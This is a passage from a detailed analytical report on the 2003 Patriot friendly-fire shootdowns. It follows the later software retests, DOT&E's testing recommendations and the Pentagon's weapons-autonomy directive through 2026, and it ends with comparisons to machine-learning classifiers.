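The Board's task force similarly recommended, in unclassified extracts from its full report, a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and training with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues warned that adding the false tracks of 2003 to the training scenarios would not be enough, because the next war would bring different anomalies. Crews had to learn that the software would usually be right but sometimes wrong, and how to tell when it was wrong.

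This agreement is meaningful because the task force finished its work in June 2004, four months before Hawley's team briefed Vane. Still, Hawley was not a neutral investigator, which weakens the study, although he may have been right both in 1992 and in 2004. He had warned about Patriot's automatic mode since 1992 and told his director at the outset that the shootdowns did not surprise him. The project's first technical report, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), has the same title as his unpublished 1992 paper.

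The method also worked backwards from two accidents, which makes it hard to tell how much each factor contributed. Hawley describes no systematic comparison with crews who saw false missile tracks and did not fire, and there must have been many of them. Such a comparison might have shown whether experience or training affected crews' decisions to fire when a false track persisted. The crews' restraint would not necessarily disprove automation bias, however, since the computers corrected most false tracks themselves.

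Some evidence from outside the Army supports the emphasis on organisation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compared Army and Navy air defence, using Patriot and Aegis. The Georgetown research centre CSET concluded in a summary of the work that training, doctrine and certification can build automation bias into the way an organisation uses a technology, and that efforts to reduce the bias can succeed without ruling out accidents. Aegis is an example of both. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The Navy then spent more than ten years researching how such crews make decisions, and concluded that they needed training in adapting to ambiguous situations and in working as teams. That research was available to the Army as a model.

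### Machine, crew or command

A week after White's death, a senator asked Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, the head of the Missile Defense Agency, whether people or machines had caused the incidents. "I think it may be both," he replied, according to the Los Angeles Times. The inquiries that followed mostly agreed with him but differed on how much each had contributed.

| Emphasis | Who stressed it | Evidence for it | Main difficulty |
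|---|---|---|---|
| Software | British board, Coyle | Broad missile criteria caught the Tornado; false missile tracks appeared in several countries | A working transponder would have saved the Tornado anyway |
| IFF | Central Command on the Tornado, Defense Science Board | The Tornado did not reply; Mode 4 had done badly in exercises | No published finding blames IFF for the Hornet's loss |
| Rules of engagement | British board, Coyle | A missile label and an unanswered challenge were enough to permit fire | Stricter rules expose batteries to real missiles |
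| Crews | Army board, Vane | Training relied on drills; another battery held fire on the second Hornet | Crews followed their training and had little independent evidence |
| Command and communications | British board, Defense Science Board | The Tornado battery had no data link; an order from the command post preceded the Hornet launch | Shared data can also spread a false track |

Raytheon's spokesman, Guy Shields, told SpaceNews that the Board's report had confirmed that Patriot performed as designed. He also pointed out to MIT Technology Review that two of the three main shortfalls went beyond Patriot. The third, however, concerned Patriot's own software, displays and procedures. Even if Patriot performed as designed, the design was flawed, because the Tornado met the criteria that engineers had written for identifying missiles.

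Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who had exposed Patriot's poor record in 1991, suspected a simpler malfunction. He suggested that interference between batteries had created false targets, which the computers then matched with real aircraft nearby. He also thought something was wrong with the interceptors' homing, because in two cases they had locked on to aircraft flying paths very different from those of their supposed targets. The false-target theory fits the loss of the Hornet well, but the loss of the Tornado can be explained without it. Postol was working from public information, and neither Raytheon nor the Army has confirmed his account.

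Automation alone was not sufficient to cause the Tornado's loss, since the same software would not have engaged the jet if its transponder had worked. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* therefore goes too far in arguing that automation and its speed were probably sufficient on their own, although other systems might have prevented the loss.

Ding looks for an earlier cause in how the Pentagon buys software. He compares three theories. The first is that accidents inevitably result from unforeseen interactions in complex, fast systems. The second emphasises the training and culture of operators. The third, Ding's own, is that accidents result from a development process in which contractors settle the design before soldiers get to try it, so testers find problems too late to fix them. He notes that as early as 1983, Congress's audit office reported that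 the Army had believed it necessary to proceed with production of Patriot although tests had found major problems.

He accepts that unforeseen interactions explain much of the Hornet's loss. For the Tornado, he cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wrote that operational testers had identified the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody had corrected it or included it in operator training. Scharre's account is more specific than Hawley's published accounts of the tests, but it may not be independent of them, since Scharre wrote the preface to Hawley's 2017 essay.

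The development process cannot explain everything. For example, a battery went to war before its communications equipment arrived, and software contractors did not make that decision. Ding also doubts that more experience would have reduced the risk much, because the crews had so little time and information. Alpha Battery's decision not to fire on the second Hornet is evidence against Ding's view.

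Central Command's account of the first Hornet gives some support to those who blame the command post. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command stated in its summary that the post had "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that soldiers had violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status". The first statement is closer to Hawley's story of an order to get ready than to newspaper reports of an order to fire. The second complicates his view that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, though Central Command did not say which procedures were violated and disciplined nobody.

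In December 2004 the Army published an account that reported nine intercepts in nine attempts and expressed regret for the three deaths. It gave no cause for either shootdown and referred readers to Central Command. It also said that Patriot's operators received "extensive training in a highly realistic, joint service environment", although the Army's own board had criticised Patriot training as limited and dominated by drills. The Army may have been describing improvements made since the war, but it did not acknowledge the criticism.

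The changes it announced reveal more about what it thought had gone wrong. They included better software for identifying, classifying and matching tracks, and satellite radios to connect battalion command posts with the headquarters that controlled identification and engagement.

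## Software fixes and retests since 2004

After the war the Army worked on Patriot's faults mainly through numbered software releases called Post-Deployment Builds (PDBs). Between 2006 and 2017 it ran operational tests with soldiers on four of them, PDB-6, 6.5, 7 and 8. DOT&E published short summaries of the results and recommended ways to catch the kinds of fault that had appeared in Iraq.

### What the test office asked for

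In its fiscal 2004 entry on Patriot, DOT&E wrote that it did not yet have enough data from the war for a full evaluation. The data it had suggested that the Army needed one or two more flight mission simulators to test a battalion instead of a single battery. The Army also needed to test Patriot during joint and coalition exercises, with many types of aircraft, sensors and weapons present.

DOT&E formally recommended both a year later in its entry *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*. It added that the simulators should present realistic types and numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". In fiscal 2006 it asked the Army to upgrade the simulators to model IFF and electronic countermeasures such as jamming.

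This advice covered most of what the pre-war tests had lacked. The request about IFF suggests that the simulator still had no proper model of it in 2006. If so, the 2002 testers probably couldn't have used the simulator to compare a jet that answers a challenge with one that doesn't, but they could have flown a real jet with its transponder off past a battery.

DOT&E tracked some of its advice for more than a decade:

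| Advice | First made (fiscal year) | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| One or two more simulators | 2004 | The Army had a second by 2007 and used both in an operational test that ended in 2010 |
| Testing in joint and coalition exercises | 2004 | Open in 2007, in 2010 and every year from 2012 to 2017; not mentioned from 2018 to 2020 |
| Friendly aircraft in the simulator load | 2005 | Planned in 2007 for the PDB-6.5 test; no public result |
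| IFF in the simulators | 2006 | Open in 2007, 2010 and 2012; off the open list in 2013 |
| A flight test against an anti-radiation missile | 2007 | Targets failed in December 2007; still open in 2017 |
| Better operator training | 2010 | Open every year from 2012 to 2017 |

The Army seems to have finished the IFF upgrade, or at least agreed to it. In fiscal 2012 DOT&E had 11 open recommendations for Patriot. In 2013 it listed seven of them as still open and counted the other four, including the IFF upgrade, as satisfactorily addressed. But another of the four was an experiment that the Army was supposed to run before the PDB-8 operational test, which was then at least two years away, so DOT&E may sometimes have counted a recommendation as addressed once the Army had agreed to carry it out.

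The recommendation about exercises made the least progress. DOT&E gave no reason for the delay, but a plausible one is that exercises are meant to train the participants, whereas testers want to control events and repeat a scenario with one thing changed. In fiscal 2018 DOT&E stopped printing its list of unfinished items for Patriot, so the recommendation was no longer listed, although there had been no public report that the Army had carried it out.

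The Army did some joint testing. The PDB-6 test included a demonstration that connected Patriot to other air defence systems, some live and some virtual, and showed a marked improvement since 2002. The PDB-6.5 test had no such phase, and DOT&E complained that PDB-7 testing lacked a robust one. The PDB-8 test included interoperability trials in June 2017, but DOT&E kept the exercise item open that year, so it evidently did not accept the trials as a substitute.

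### PDB-6 and the Fire Coordination Center

PDB-6 was the Army's first large software response to the shootdowns. The Army tested it from the summer of 2006 to early 2007 in a limited user test, which is a smaller operational test than an IOT&E. Hawley and his colleagues from the Army Research Laboratory evaluated human performance.

The Army expanded the test to include a new way of controlling fire. It added a Fire Coordination Center, loosely modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy Aegis cruiser, to the battalion's command post. If it worked, the centre would decide when to fire, replacing the usual pairing of the battery's van and the battalion's Information and Coordination Central. Hawley took this as an implicit admission that two people in a van could no longer run engagements. The centre had to give its staff a better picture of the airspace, and they had to act on it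 in time to stop a missile. Acting in time was harder, because each extra person or radio call takes up part of a very short engagement.

From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare for the trial. The crews completed their scheduled training but did not reach the expected level of skill, and they practised air battles, the core of the test, too little. The team warned that poorly prepared crews would make it hard to tell whether the new software or the new centre had helped.

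According to Hawley, fratricides like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" during the test, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. Nobody was hurt, because these were test engagements. Hawley did not give a count or say how the software had labeled the friendly aircraft.

Crews were still shooting down friendly aircraft in the test, which included the Army's main repair, but DOT&E's public summary in the fiscal 2007 *PATRIOT/MEADS CAP* entry does not mention friendly fire. The summary describes Patriot's performance against cruise missiles and aircraft as "mixed" and reports that the system met its requirements against some ballistic missiles but not others.

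Hawley's account is credible because he took part in the test and published his criticism through the Army's own laboratory, but it is less useful for finding the cause. Poor training could explain many of the wrong engagements, but better-trained crews would not have stopped the software from dropping tracks. The test was also limited to one battery at a time on the simulator, as in 2002, because the second simulator had not arrived in time.

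The Army Evaluation Center concluded that PDB-6 demanded more skill from operators than the Army's training standard provided, and DOT&E published a similar finding. These findings pointed to a known danger, but the people requesting a conditional release of PDB-6 to units mostly ignored the human problems and made what Hawley called the usual "all is well with the system" comments. The conditions attached to the release are not public, so it is unclear whether they addressed these problems.

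There is little public record of the Fire Coordination Center. DOT&E does not mention it in its published results for PDB-6.5, PDB-7 or PDB-8. *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) still describes the van, with about three operators, as the crewed part of a Patriot unit, so the new centre does not seem to have replaced the van.

### A classification test without targets

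The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss had called for narrower criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile. A flight test against a realistic target could show whether Patriot would still recognise real anti-radiation missiles with narrower criteria.

The Army first ran a test in which a Patriot battery tracked a realistic anti-radiation missile without shooting at it. DOT&E reported in its fiscal 2008 *PATRIOT/MEADS CAP* entry that the radar found and followed the target and an operator classified it by hand, but did not explain why the operator did this. The software may have failed to recognise the missile, or the Army may have decided after the Tornado's loss that a person should make that classification. The operators also made procedural errors, which the Army later corrected.

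In December 2007 the Army planned to intercept two more such targets, which would have checked the corrected procedures and improvements to the classification algorithms. Both targets failed soon after launch, so the Army learned nothing about the procedures or the algorithms. Nine years later it still had not flown the test and, according to DOT&E, deferred an anti-radiation missile flight to 2021 because no target was available.

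A successful test, like the 2002 flights, would not have shown whether Patriot mistook aircraft for missiles. Testing for this by flying friendly aircraft past a battery on awkward approaches would have cost much less than using missile targets, because nothing has to be shot down.

The Army tested the next build, PDB-6.5, at White Sands Missile Range and in Huntsville, Alabama, in late 2008, and the results were more direct evidence that the problem persisted. The system met most of its objectives, but in some ground tests it misclassified targets, engaged targets it should have left alone, failed to engage others and sometimes used too many interceptors, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2009 *PATRIOT/MEADS CAP* entry.

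DOT&E published no counts and did not say which targets Patriot had wrongly engaged. Some may have been friendly aircraft, but Patriot also should not engage a ballistic missile heading for empty ground. The finding therefore shows that classification and engagement errors persisted five years after the war, but not that Patriot was still mistaking jets for missiles.

The Army had identified 102 critical tasks for operating Patriot. In May 2009, shortly before the operational test, it held a trial of the crews' instructions for these tasks at Fort Bliss. It confirmed the instructions for 19 tasks, made minor changes to 19 and rewrote 46. It could not test the other 18 because it lacked the money and time for the parts of the trial in which the battery moves and sustains itself in the field.

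That test ran from November 2009 to July 2010 and was the first to use two synchronised simulators, which let the battalion's staff receive and combine tracks from two batteries, as they would in a war. In 2007 DOT&E had expected the Army to add live friendly aircraft to the simulated targets, but it did not mention whether any flew when it summarised the completed test in its fiscal 2010 entry. It reported in that entry that Patriot had improved against some types of threat and got worse against others, and that the system's complexity had "exceeded the current operator capabilities and training".

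Testing with two batteries still can't show what happens when five or six radars contribute slightly different tracks, which is closer to what Pike described in Kuwait.

### PDB-7 and PDB-8

The Army ran the operational test of PDB-7 at White Sands from May 2012 to January 2013. In the preceding ground tests, Patriot had sometimes failed to send messages properly and had trouble combining bearings from different batteries to locate a target. The main test combined simulator runs, sustained operations in the field and live firing. The Army planned equal numbers of simulator runs with and without a new version of the PAC-3 interceptor. It completed all the runs without the new interceptor but at first only a fifth of those with it, because Patriot was too often out of order.

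Two problems that had little to do with the software made the test easier or harder than combat. The Army had transferred many experienced operators to units about to deploy, which left the test unit with very uneven skills. During the live firing, the crews overheard the range's communications and learned when the targets were launching. DOT&E then asked for unannounced launches in future tests, which are necessary to test whether operators can tell a real attack from a false one.

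The published result was much like the previous one, with better performance against some threats and worse against others. The details are in a classified report from April 2013.

PDB-8 addressed the faults of 2003 more explicitly, with stated aims that included better combat identification, better IFF and fewer false tracks. The Army was still working on false tracks 13 years after the Hornet's loss, which suggests that earlier builds had not solved the problem, though some of the later false tracks may have had other causes.

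In ground tests in 2015, Patriot's PDB-8 software did not always detect, classify and discriminate targets properly, and it sometimes chose the wrong interceptor. Its training software occasionally generated spurious alerts. PDB-8 was also worse than PDB-7 at limiting identification friend or foe (IFF) challenges, and it sent too many. Similar overloads had jammed aircraft transponders before the war. The Army changed the software and planned to check the fix in the operational test.

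That test, a full initial operational test and evaluation (IOT&E), ran from September 2016 to November 2017. Soldiers operated the system in the field at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, fought simulated battles from February to April 2017, and tested data links with other systems in June. In three live firings, Patriot hit all five targets, four ballistic missiles and one cruise missile. The Army postponed a shot at a jamming aircraft to 2021.

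DOT&E concluded that PDB-8 matched or exceeded PDB-7 in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. It also reported unspecified shortfalls in effectiveness, the same weakness in training and new problems in how people and equipment worked together. DOT&E put its full findings in a classified report in April 2018. The public summaries do not show whether the IFF repair worked, how often false tracks appeared, or whether the simulated battles included friendly aircraft. The test results supported decisions to field PDB-8 and to start full production of the new interceptor.

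In February 2020, two interceptors missed because the Army had updated their software with a new process that contained a mistake. Engineers had tested the software in the laboratory before the flight, but they loaded it with a different process and so didn't find the mistake. DOT&E reported that the Army then corrected the update process and changed its checks to detect similar errors.

### Crews, automatic mode and Mode 5

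By 2007 the Army's air defence school was working on a training programme that put deliberate practice and active thinking ahead of drills. Hawley's team had helped demonstrate the new methods with a unit, a demonstration Hawley called a tentative first step.

DOT&E found training inadequate in the operational tests of all four builds. Its fiscal 2014 entry, *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)*, reported that there was no money to fix the training and that management had decided to accept the risk to the test's results. The uneven crews of 2012 could partly explain one bad finding, but not four over 11 years. DOT&E criticised preparation for "complex Patriot engagements" and did not say how well crews recognised friendly aircraft.

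The next build, PDB-8.1, may have helped by giving crews a new interface to replace what Raytheon called "pixellated shapes and a complex directory system", as Janes reported. Faster access to a track's speed and history could have helped Echo Battery's crew in 2003, since nobody there opened the tab with that information before the launch. A clearer display does not correct a wrong label, though, and may make it more convincing.

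The firmest change is that a person must now authorise every launch. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Army no longer uses automatic mode because of past fratricides, although the mode remains in the system.

This would probably have prevented the Hornet's loss if Hawley is right that the command post meant only to ready the launchers. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew that shot it down launched by hand.

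The Defense Science Board had also wanted the Pentagon to fix Mode 4 IFF. The longer-term plan was to replace it with Mode 5, its encrypted successor. The Army could not test Patriot's Mode 5 equipment with PDB-6.5 in 2008 because the Federal Aviation Administration feared that it might also transmit in Mode S, which civil air traffic control uses. The Army disabled the Mode S function to satisfy the agency. PDB-8 was then supposed to improve Mode 5, but its first version sent too many IFF challenges.

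With a more reliable IFF system, fewer friendly aircraft fail to reply, but even a Mode 5 transponder can't reply without power, which the Tornado's transponder had probably lost. The safety of an aircraft in that situation would still depend on the Patriot's classification criteria and crew, and public test results showed unresolved problems with both.

### The new network and radar

The Army's most ambitious fix is a new command network, the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which connects operations centres, radars and launchers so that a crew can use tracks from sensors other than its own. IBCS would give a battery as isolated as the one that shot down the Tornado a much better picture of the airspace, but only if the battery's equipment had arrived. The network can also spread a wrongly matched track to everyone connected to it, so testing it with one radar misses much of what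 could go wrong.

In November 2023, the Army held the first of a planned yearly series of combined air defence tests at White Sands. DOT&E's *Integrated Fires Test Campaign (IFTC)*, from its fiscal 2024 report, describes three days of simulation and four days of live flying without opposition. The test used one radar, one operations centre and four simulated Patriot launchers. Only the Army's own air and missile defence community took part. DOT&E judged the test inadequate for assessing how well the new radar would work in combat, because the simulation tools were immature and had not been accredited (formally approved as realistic enough for the purpose).

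The radar was the Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS), which Raytheon builds to support Patriot's interceptors. It covers all directions at once, while the older Patriot radar faces one way. In the 2024 campaign, the Army planned to run LTAMDS and a new short-range launcher on separate networks, which would let it assess each system but not how the two would share tracks. It planned to connect several new radars and launchers on one network for the first time in the 2026 campaign.

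Even a modest live test needs aircraft, and the Army does not have enough fixed-wing aircraft. DOT&E hoped the combined campaigns would be large enough to attract Air Force and Navy support, and it recommended that future campaigns include other services where appropriate. This recommendation is a narrower version of its 2004 advice.

Four days of flying also provide little evidence about rare errors. Even 400 friendly passes without a wrong label would be statistically consistent with an error rate that would produce about 300 wrong labels in a campaign of 41,000 flights.

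LTAMDS had a longer assessment from July to December 2024, with three prototypes and a live missile firing. In *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)*, from the fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E calls the radar "not currently suitable" because of its low reliability and the time it takes to set up and pack away. DOT&E also rejected the accreditation of the simulation for this test, so the assessment did not show how well LTAMDS works against ballistic missiles or survives anti-radiation missiles. The findings on aircraft and cruise missiles went into a classified report. The Army planned to use the 2026 campaign to prepare two specially configured radars for Guam and hold the full IOT&E later.

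DOT&E completed a classified report on the IOT&E of IBCS in March 2023 and asked the Army to correct the deficiencies it found, according to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*. A follow-on test ended on 2 October 2025 with a live firing in what Pierce (2025), in *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, described as a contested environment. Soldiers used IBCS to intercept two mock cruise missiles. The manufacturer's release, Northrop Grumman's *integrated battle command system intercepts cruise missiles in key test* (2025), adds that the system connected with US Navy participants. The Navy connection is progress on joint testing, but neither account mentions friendly aircraft that the crews had to recognise and avoid engaging.

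The Army was also still updating Patriot's own software. In June 2025, a Patriot system running a new build tracked, classified and destroyed a manoeuvring mock aircraft that was jamming the radar. DOT&E did not observe this developmental flight test and did not have to approve its plan. Operational testing of the build was due to begin in fiscal 2026.

No public report shows that the Army now tests Patriot, LTAMDS or IBCS in airspace as crowded with friendly aircraft as Iraq's was in 2003. The classified reports may describe such tests, at least in simulation. But the exercise recommendation was still open when DOT&E last listed it, and the live tests DOT&E has described since then were small.

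In the introduction to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E called live testing of all combat scenarios "simply not feasible" and argued that simulation must extend what testers can examine. That is reasonable for a sky with hundreds of aircraft, but only if testers can trust the simulations. According to *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, in the same report, the Missile Defense Agency still lacked an accredited model of Patriot for its ground tests.

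Combat data could help check such a model. Patriot batteries have been defending Ukraine, where friendly aircraft fly in the same skies as Russian missiles and drones. DOT&E wrote that it had no access to the Army's data for assessing Patriot's performance, much as it had lacked data on Iraq in 2004.

DOT&E also has fewer people to examine whatever data it gets. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian positions cut from 126 to 30 and its contractor support ended within a week, according to GAO findings reported in Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Hegseth projected in his memo that this would save $300 million a year. DOT&E staff who assess individual programmes warned GAO that the services could use fast-track procurement to avoid legally required operational testing.

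## Weapons-autonomy policy and later friendly-fire losses, 2012 to 2026

In November 2012, nine years after the shootdowns, Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a general policy on weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. It does not mention Patriot, but one of its two stated purposes is to limit failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted it, has often discussed the Patriot shootdowns since.

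The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the new version, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023), but several wording changes are relevant to what went wrong in 2003.

### Patriot's place in the directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. Patriot fits that definition in automatic mode, but in semi-automatic mode it is closer to the "semi-autonomous" category, in which an operator selects each target.

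An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised ones used for "static defense" of an occupied installation against attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers. A Patriot battery guarding an airfield clearly qualifies, but Echo Battery, which drove into Iraq to protect a helicopter base, is a less obvious case.

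The exemption covers only the senior review. The testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them, so Patriot has to meet those rules in either mode.

Still, Patriot loses a safeguard by skipping the review. Since 2023, reviewers have had to verify that a weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", which must include friendly aircraft. The testing section has no equivalent requirement, so the directive's most direct protection for people who are not targets is in a review that air defence weapons can usually avoid.

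### Would the directive have required a crowded test?

The main testing clause requires weapons to "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". In 2012 the Pentagon wrote that testing and training would "ensure" this. In 2023 it replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence". Scharre (2023), who annotated the text, calls this a softer requirement.

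The newer wording is more accurate, since no test can rule out an error. But the Pentagon did not specify how much confidence is enough, or what rate of wrong engagements it would accept. Those two figures determine how large the test must be. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system makes no more than one wrong engagement per 1,000 friendly passes takes about 3,000 error-free passes, and a limit of one per 100,000 requires about 300,000. The 2023 directive makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but contains no figures.

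The clause also describes realism in terms of the enemy. The 2023 version adds that adversaries should take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", but neither version mentions friendly traffic, neighbouring batteries or other services' aircraft. A planner could satisfy much of this wording with one battery, a simulator and well-modelled threats. The Army did something close to this in 2002, in a test that DOT&E judged adequate against existing and postulated threats.

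Other parts of the directive could support the case for a larger test. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, which covers a friendly jet mistaken for a missile. The 2023 version dropped the 2012 requirement that the engagement cause damage, so a shot that narrowly misses a friendly aircraft now counts too.

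Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". In 2012 the Pentagon specified that this included behaviour resulting from the effects of "complex operational environments" on the weapon, which describes well the false tracks caused by several radars operating close together. It cut that phrase in 2023, removing probably the best argument in the text for testing many batteries in heavy friendly air traffic.

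So the directive would have supported a request for such a test before the war, but a planner could have complied without one. Patriot's later history supports this. The Army ran the operational test of PDB-8 in 2016 and 2017, when the 2012 wording was in force. DOT&E had been asking since 2004 for tests in joint and coalition exercises, and its request was still open when the PDB-8 test ended. The classified results may describe more crowded simulations, but the directive evidently did not lead to the exercises DOT&E wanted.

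The Pentagon's policy covers everything from homing missiles to air defence networks, so it can hardly list scenarios for each weapon. That detail belongs in the test plans, which DOT&E approves for major programmes. The policy's strength therefore depends on DOT&E, which has lost most of its staff. The administration also proposed cutting DOT&E's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

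### Clauses that fit 2003 better

Two additions from 2023 come closer to the events of 2003 than the main testing clause does.

The first is a duty to monitor fielded weapons and identify when changes in their design or surroundings call for more testing. This would have applied in Kuwait in February 2003, where batteries were working unusually close together and an officer was reporting false missiles every day. But the invasion was weeks away, and a proper test could have taken months. The clause does not oblige anyone to stop using the weapon or take it out of automatic mode during the testing. The directive includes a principle that people should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but it applies to AI capabilities, and Patriot's hand-written rules may not count as AI.

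The other addition is that a weapon's controls should be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by displaying which actions the operators must take and which the system will take by itself. If Hawley's account of the Hornet's loss is right, the tactical director lacked this information when he ordered the launchers to ready. A test for that confusion needs only a command post, one simulated battery in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, and an officer who doesn't know what is being tested.

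The directive's rule on software updates is weaker. After the initial operational test, the services must check that changes have not degraded "critical safety features". A fault present in both the old and new versions would pass this check, as in the Army's 1996 comparison of two Patriot configurations.

### The directive in late 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Public reporting does not make clear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 edition is the latest whose wording can be confirmed.

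Much of the argument is about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating them over rewriting them. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system. That could matter for air defence, because the mistake about Nathan White's Hornet passed through two batteries and a command post. Under the CSIS definition, testing one battery would test only part of the weapon system.

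In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the policy's review process into law and set criteria for testing, the Arms Control Association reported. The bill would require DOT&E to make sure that weapons work as expected in realistic environments. That wording comes almost directly from the directive, so the draft has the same gap on friendly traffic.

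Two of its other provisions would have been more useful in 2003. One would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could have connected the false missiles in Jordan with those in Kuwait. The other would require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. None of the data recorders in White's case worked, so this provision would help only if someone also maintained the equipment.

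The House Armed Services Committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put stronger guardrails in the bill. Meanwhile the Pentagon was organising to use more of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

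### What writers draw from the case

Scharre introduced Hawley's 2017 essay as a source of lessons for the autonomous weapons the Pentagon was then planning. He attributed the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. That is a fair reading of the inquiries, and it makes the shootdowns hard to cite as support for any single remedy.

Hawley doubted that policy wording changes much. For about 20 years, he wrote, air defence systems had operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined and that had little effect on how the Army built or used them. In practice, people considered it met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". He thought an automated weapon with a badly trained crew was in effect fully automated, whatever its official category. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has also lacked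 a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association.

Hawley also wrote that human-factors specialists are very weak at predicting when errors will happen and how many there will be, but very good at predicting what kinds will happen. If so, testers can know in advance which kinds of errors to stage. Patriot's later tests give this claim some support. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in those tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

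*Hands on the Trigger*, an April 2026 paper from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites both shootdowns. It argues that a human supervisor under time pressure ends up approving whatever the machine proposes, and it calls for Congress to impose two requirements.

One proposal is to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. ARI argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after about seven. Its sources include a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, whose task differs a good deal from reading a Patriot display. The Tornado shootdown is also a poor example for this proposal, because the Patriot crew launched by hand and probably had far more than five seconds, so the rule would have changed nothing.

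The Hornet shootdown is a better example, because a pause after the order to ready the launchers might have let someone cancel the launch. But ARI would exempt defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay, and that exemption might well cover Patriot, the weapon ARI uses to justify the rule, when it faces a ballistic missile.

### Certification before the contract

ARI's other proposal is more relevant to Patriot's history. It would require an AI system to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. The supplier would record the results on a "model card", a standard document listing the system's training data and the gaps in it, the conditions in which the system has been validated, its known failure modes, and unsuitable uses.

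Patriot had no such document. An honest one written in late 2002 might have recorded that the simulator tests covered one battery at a time, that the software was prone to misclassifying tracks, and that nobody had shown it to be reliable with many batteries close together. A battalion commander who read this in Kuwait would have had some grounds for keeping his batteries out of automatic mode. Hawley's main complaint about the test results was that they never reached the operators, and a card could have given them that information.

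The timing is harder to defend. ARI wants certification before the contract because design choices are largely fixed by the time a weapon reaches the field, and Hawley agrees that testing comes too late. But he also writes that developers often need trial and error with prototypes and expert users to find out whether people and automation work well together. For a weapon like Patriot, the contract pays for the prototypes, so in the 1970s there would have been little to certify except the plans. The Army has also replaced Patriot's software many times since, and certifying one version provides little information about the next.

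The proposal makes more sense for a commercial AI model that already exists when the Pentagon buys it. Even then, somebody must have the power to act on the card. The Army took Patriot to war even though DOT&E had warned two years earlier of "high priority" problems with classification.

### Patriot and learned classifiers

Many people now cite Patriot in arguments about machine learning, although the system did not use it. ARI acknowledges the difference and warns that even the designers of a learned classifier may be unable to explain a particular output.

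Rare errors add up in the same way for Patriot and for systems that use trained models, and both are at risk of shared errors. Copies of one trained model tend to make the same mistake on the same input, so agreement between them is weak confirmation, as it was between the batteries tracking White's jet.

Changed conditions are also a problem for automated systems. ARI's example is Maven, a Pentagon system that finds objects in imagery. Its training images came from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added images from there. Patriot's closest equivalent is the automatic mode it inherited from Safeguard, which was built for a very different battle. The Tornado shootdown was nearly the reverse of Maven's problem, because Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles were too general for Iraq.

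Operators can trust both older software and learned models too much. The false missile on Echo Battery's Patriot display looked highly credible. That does not support ARI's suggestion that older systems gave operators warning signs when they failed, whereas a learned model can be wrong with high confidence.

The main difference between Patriot and a learned classifier is that an engineer could have read Patriot's rules. Given the anti-radiation missile criteria and a typical approach to Ali Al Salem, the engineer could have worked out on paper, without a flight test, that a descending jet with a dead transponder might qualify as a missile. With a learned classifier, the engineer would have to run examples to see how it labels them.

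How much this matters depends on the size of the input. Suppose a classifier uses speed, descent rate and heading, each divided into 100 steps, and whether the aircraft replied to IFF. The number of combinations is

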